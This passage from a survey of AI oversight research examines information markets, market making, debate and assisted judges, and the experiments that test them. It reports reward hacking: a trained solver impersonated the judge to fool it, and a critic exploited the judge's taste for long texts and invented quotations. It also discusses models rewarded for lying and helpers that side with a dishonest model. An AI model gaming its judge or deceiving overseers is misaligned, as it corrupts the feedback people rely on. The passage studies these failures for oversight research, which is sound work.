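Even in equilibrium, H may not get the most useful information. The paper illustrates this with the argument that is too costly to defend. H initially values option A at 1 and option B at 0, but would value A at 0 and B at 1 if H knew everything the model knows.

| What H has heard | Better option, as H sees it | Cost of the latest fact |
|---|---|---|
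| Nothing | A | – |
| A fact in favour of B | B | Almost nothing |
| A rebuttal | A | Almost nothing |
| A reply to the rebuttal | B | 100 |

The best thing to say is the fact in favour of B, which costs almost nothing and would lead H to the right option. But a second copy could then give the rebuttal and earn 1. A third copy would earn 1 for restoring the right answer but pay 100 to do it, so it would stay silent. H would end up preferring A, and the first copy would get −1. The first copy foresees this, so it says nothing and H chooses A.

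Spending 100 to improve a decision by 1 would not be worthwhile, so the third copy's silence is reasonable. The problem is the cheap rebuttal, which is misleading but profitable because nobody will pay to answer it.

The loss in this example is only 1, but the bound that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove would allow a loss of up to 100, so it would be useful only where good arguments take little work to defend. Li and colleagues have already proved a bound for their form of debate, though it concerns the work needed to find a flawed claim.

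### Consulting the market before buying

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different design, called recursive inspection, for cases where sellers already have the information and only need to look it up. It starts from the buyer's inspection paradox, in which buyers need to see information to know what it is worth but have no reason to pay once they have seen it.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) addresses this with a language model that reads the information on the buyer's behalf, decides what to buy and forgets the rest. In a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers, buyers produced better answers when their models could read the passages before buying than when the models could see only details such as titles.

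An assistant that has read an offer may still lack context that would change the offer's value. Suppose the news of the pilots' vote costs 0.10, in the same units as the score. Without recursive inspection, the assistant expects a gain of 0.311 and buys the news. With recursive inspection, it first asks the market for help in deciding whether to buy, and another seller offers the record of past settlements. With both facts, H's forecast would improve by only 0.044, so the assistant turns down the news.

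A second assistant helps the first decide whether to buy the record of settlements, and it can also ask the market for help. The chain of assistants continues to a fixed depth. The deepest assistant decides first, and each decision above it can draw on everything the deeper assistants bought.

Keeping all the purchases matters because information bought for one decision may be useful for another. In the paper's example, a buyer can eat raw legumes (toxic), rice (somewhat unhealthy) or boiled legumes (the best option). Sellers offer two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. To help the buyer choose between them, another seller offers a third fact, that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer could use the third fact only to choose between the first two, and not to choose a meal, the best it could do would be to buy the warning about legumes and eat rice. With recursive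 inspection, the buyer still knows about boiling when choosing the meal and eats boiled legumes.

### How the assistant differs from an amplified judge

Like an amplified judge, the assistant asks further questions before deciding. But an amplified judge can split a question in any way, while the assistant only asks for help deciding whether to buy what someone is offering. The assistant also gets its answers from sellers who want to make a sale. A seller can profit by exposing a weakness in another seller's offer, whereas a copy of M that advises an amplified judge has no such incentive. This advantage depends on the sellers knowing different things. If they were all copies of one model, they could all miss the same weaknesses.

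Each assistant also knows the whole chain of decisions that led to its own decision. The people lower down in an HCH tree may not know that chain, so they can answer the original question again without noticing.

Forgetting has no counterpart in amplification, and it may not protect sellers completely. An earlier post on recursive information markets, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, points out that the decision to buy information can reveal its content. For example, people are more likely to buy evidence that Bigfoot exists than evidence that it doesn't, so a purchase suggests that the evidence supports Bigfoot's existence.

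### What the optimality theorem covers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that recursive inspection gives the buyer at least as much expected utility, after paying for information, as any other admissible protocol of the same depth. A protocol is admissible if the buyer cannot use information offered to help with a decision without paying for it. The expected utilities are averages taken before the buyer knows what the sellers will offer.

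The theorem does not guarantee the best result in hindsight. A buyer who already knew everything on offer would always prefer to buy only the facts needed for the final decision and skip those that helped to choose them. The theorem also assumes that the buyer calculates every expected value correctly. It treats the offers as given, so it does not show that sellers will offer the most useful information. The paper describes a working server for such a market but no experiment on whether it improves people's decisions.

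The theorem also doesn't apply to training. The earlier post suggested using almost the same market in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The model would sell information to human raters and their assistants, and its profits would be its reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think recursive inspection is unsuitable for this, because a model in training has to produce new information for each question, which takes a lot of resources. For training they offer the marginal value mechanism, but the only results about it are the equilibrium result and the counterexample about the cost of defence.

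## What experiments have shown

No published experiment has fully tested market making or assisted debate, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover a part. A full test of either would need a judge who knows less than the models and questions with known answers. For market making, it would also need an adversary trained to win and a predictor trained on the judge's final verdicts, with the known answers kept out of training and used only to check the predictor. For assisted debate, it would also need debaters trained to win and a comparison between judges with and without help from the model.

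### Market making with untrained models

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Cameron Holmes wrote a toy version of the procedure for a 2024 course on AI alignment, with open-weight language models playing the roles. Holmes had not yet written the code to update the models after each run, so neither M nor Adv could learn. The notebook showed that such models can act out the procedure, but Holmes did not present it as evidence that market making works.

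In November 2025, Gho and colleagues ran a broader experiment with 16 models and five sets of questions with known answers. The sets cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas from advice forums (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgment (ETHICS).

In each run, the same model played both M and Adv. M gave a claim, its reasoning and a forecast between 0 and 1. Adv read all three and wrote one sentence meant to move the forecast as far as possible. M then judged again after reading Adv's arguments. The run ended when the forecast had settled, or after ten judgments. The table shows the change in accuracy between M's first and last judgments, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

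| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The gains varied widely between models. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes almost entirely from its largest model, which improved by 16.96 points, while the other three improved by about 1 point on average. The largest gain overall was 20.08 points, for a medium-sized Qwen model on the justice questions. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, by at most 3.46 points. Gho and colleagues give no margins of error, so many of the smaller changes in either direction may be noise.

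They also report that medium-sized models gain the most. This is true of the Qwen family, where the change on TruthfulQA rises from −1.52 points for the smallest model to 13.67 for one with 8 billion parameters, then falls to 5.70 for the largest. But the largest Llama model gained the most of its family on the same questions, and the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models gained more than the other two.

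The experiment meets only one of the conditions for a full test, the one about known answers. It had no human participants and did not train the models. M and Adv had the same knowledge, and the prompt told Adv not to make up information. M also had no judge to predict. It gave its own answer and changed it in response to arguments, which is closer to H's role in Hubinger's design. The results are therefore evidence about whether a judge benefits from arguments chosen to change its answer. They do not show that a predictor can learn to give the improved answer before seeing any arguments, which is the purpose of market making.

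Gho and colleagues also claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. Readers cannot check this because the paper contains no debate results and does not explain how the debates worked. In the conclusion, they add that debate produced larger gains than market making in some configurations.

### Would asking again have worked as well?

The experiment compares M's first answer with its final answer, which may come after nine more attempts. Some models might improve just by answering the question again. A fairer control would give M the same number of attempts without an adversary, or take the majority of ten independent answers. The appendix gives the prompts, the computing time and graphs of the gains by model size, but no such control.

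A later paper by many of the same researchers, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), has a partial substitute, in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters revised its own answers over three rounds. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%, though part of the fall may be noise, since the same model scored 70.2% elsewhere in the paper. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

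Repetition alone can therefore make answers worse, which makes it more plausible that Adv's arguments caused the gains in the earlier experiment. But market making had lowered the TruthfulQA accuracy of the Llama model of that size by 0.64 points. The control is needed most for the Qwen models, which had the most consistent gains.

The main experiment in the later paper was a betting market without arguments or a judge, so it did not test Hubinger's design. Ten copies of the Llama model saw the current price and bet on the answer to each question. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

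Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For ten copies, this is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Using 40 copies did not raise it noticeably. The correlation comes partly from preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. These results support the concern that an amplified judge gains little by consulting many copies of M.

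Markets did not beat debate in every condition the paper tested. When nine of the ten agents were honest, exchanging arguments led to 74.0% accuracy and trading to 67.6%. When nine of the ten were trying to mislead, exchanging arguments led to 44.0% and trading to 59.6%. The debates had no separate judge, so these results don't compare Hubinger's design with the original debate game.

### An adversary trained to win

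*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports experiments with a trained adversary, which the market-making experiments lacked. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, fixed Gemini model judged eight separate times whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

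These models clearly learned, unlike the prover and estimator in Guan and Hou's experiment. A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the 72.6% peak and that result.

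But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations even within the limit. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

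Adv would have a similar incentive in market making if H gave too much weight to long arguments. Adv's next turn might correct the effect. Letting the solver reply similarly improved the weakened judge's verdicts, even though the solver filled its replies with capital letters and accusations.

A further test compared the critic's ability to recognize correct solutions with its ability to convince the judge. The researchers used the known answers to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Market making needs an Adv that can convince H, because M learns from H's verdict and not from Adv's own classifications.

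The experiment had no human judge and no predictor. The gap in knowledge between the judge and the solver was also small at first, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, slightly more than the solver could before training.

### People who can consult a model

Kenton and colleagues (2024), also at Google DeepMind, provide a baseline for research on assisted judges. Their judges could read a debate but had no other help. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

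*Human-AI Complementarity* tested an AI assistant that helped people directly. The study is part of Google DeepMind's work on "amplified oversight", its term for using AI to improve human supervision of AI. Crowd workers judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The assistant was a version of Gemini that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

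The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical worker. Workers did better only where the assistant was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. The researchers then tested nine forms of help on these sentences, giving each form to a separate group of workers and no help to another group. The table shows the average accuracy of individual workers in three of the groups.

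| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is not in the paper but follows from the other numbers in the row. It shows that workers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much. They did much better when the assistant was right and much worse when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the assistant was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall.

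One group saw two complete reports that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a debate with one turn per side. These workers were right 64.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the accuracy of workers with no help. They did not over-rely on the assistant, but they gained nothing when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored the reports. The assistant had also not been trained to argue for both sides.

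Combining the two sources gave the best results. Accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise taking the majority verdict of workers who had seen the quotations, gave 91.3% accuracy. The same method with unassisted workers gave 89.3%. This is good evidence that people and a model can do better together than either can alone, at least when the model's confidence indicates where it is likely to be wrong.

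In a later round, workers with more practice were right 82.7% of the time without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the assistant's full report, including its confidence, made them less accurate. Developers of an amplified judge would therefore have to keep checking whether the help still improves accuracy as H gains experience.

The experiment had a human judge and known answers, but training did not reward the assistant for influencing the workers. Even so, the results suggest that H should ask copies of M to find evidence, and be more careful about accepting their conclusions. This is a problem for the arguments in market making that cite M's answers, because those answers are conclusions.

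### Splitting a question into sub-tasks

The fact-checking assistant divided up the work itself, so the study did not test whether people can answer a hard question by working on its parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. The model split each question into an average of about nine sub-tasks and answered them. Crowd workers answered the sub-tasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the results into a final answer. In another condition, workers saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations.

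| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers without the model's help | 28.4% |
| Workers who saw two suggested answers | 38.3% |
| Workers who answered sub-tasks | 26.3% |
| The model alone | 37.7% |

The overall result for sub-tasks combines gains on some kinds of question with losses on others. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 49.2% on factual questions that required a search, and from 35.4% to 54.3% on questions about long passages. It fell from 36.1% to 16.7% on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was zero on questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, because the sub-tasks did not include that question.

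Only 17 of the 122 questions were about deception, but they had a large effect on the average. Without them, accuracy works out to about 25% for workers alone and 31% with sub-tasks. The method can therefore help when the sub-tasks suit the question, but it did not help on the questions most relevant to supervising an AI system.

Unlike in amplification, the model split the question and assembled the answer, and the workers only filled gaps. An H who chose the sub-questions might be less likely to lose sight of the original question. The workers without the model's help could also search the web and use other AI tools, so both groups had access to AI.

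The suggested answers helped mainly when the model's own answer was right, raising accuracy by 17.4 points. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though it is milder than in the fact-checking study because wrong suggestions did not make workers less accurate overall. Workers also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

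### Help while judging a debate

The closest existing test of an assisted debate judge is one condition in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. After reading a debate about an unfamiliar technology, each judge discussed the question with two language models from different companies in three rounds of short messages. The judges' accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant.

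This is weak evidence against assisted judges, because the researchers had assigned each model one of the two answers to defend. The judges therefore got a second debate they could take part in rather than neutral help. Help from other people was more effective. When groups of judges read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The judges' confidence also gave some indication of which verdicts were right. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident verdicts made up only 27.6% of the total. Developers who trained on them alone would discard most of the data and still reward a wrong answer a quarter of the time.

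A single adviser with an assigned answer usually doesn't improve accuracy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, such an adviser changed accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, for claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

The results of these comparisons depend partly on how the researchers set them up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that experiments of this kind assign the adviser a correct or incorrect answer at random, so a judge who always defers to the adviser does badly. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the same judge would be too. An assisted judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often the adviser tells the truth, which makes it a poor measure of whether the method would keep a model honest.

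### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on how honest current models happen to be. The agent score difference compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

Agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

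Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive score means that the model does better by being honest.

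They illustrate the advantage with a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model chooses the correct answer 90% of the time, this judge is 90% accurate, which may be better than any debate. But p(true) and p(false) are both 1, so the difference is zero, and the judge gives the model no reason to be honest.

Their own test used 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the agents were stronger models, some with calculators. They used a version of the measure that is based on squared errors and has a maximum of 2.

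| What the judge could use | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| An adviser to question about one answer | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored best, though only slightly ahead of a judge working alone. The low scores for the adviser matter more for amplification, because they are a warning about helpers that have an interest in the outcome. The judge was much easier to mislead when it could ask questions. The advisers had different instructions from the models that gave a single argument, so the questions may not be the only cause.

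Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did not test amplification or market making, but their software lets other researchers add new methods. For assisted debate, the score would depend on what the helpers do when M lies. Suppose that after a debate, an unaided judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false answer 0.4. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.41. If neutral helpers raise the true answer's probability to 0.8, the difference rises to 1.39.

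However, the helpers are copies of M, so if M is dishonest, they may be too. If they support whichever answer M is defending, the judge might give the true answer 0.8 in one run and the false answer 0.6 in the other. The difference in natural logs would be 0.29, which is worse than having no help. A test that used only honest helpers would not reveal this problem.

For market making, researchers could compare an M that gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 with one that gives it 0.1. If H ends up giving the true answer a probability of 0.6, the honest M has an expected loss of 0.98 and the dishonest one 1.42. If H ends up at 0.4, these losses are swapped, and the dishonest M does better by 0.44. M is therefore rewarded for honesty only if Adv's arguments leave H leaning towards the truth.

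The 0.44 also depends on setting M's forecast to 0.9. To compare the two designs on one scale, researchers could apply the original formula to H's final probabilities. If H ended at 0.6 for the true answer in both designs, both would score 0.41, regardless of M's forecast. A fair comparison would also give H the same amount to read and allow the same number of model calls in each design.

The measure works only on questions with known answers. The test makes a model dishonest by telling it to argue for a false answer, and a model that learned to deceive during training might deceive more skilfully. Market making would also need a trained Adv, since an untrained one might never find the falsehoods that H is most likely to believe.

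An average can also hide rare failures. If a method scored 1 on nine questions and −2 on a tenth, where it rewarded lying, its average would still be 0.7. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also examining the worst scores in future tests, because a single unnoticed harmful action could cause a catastrophe.
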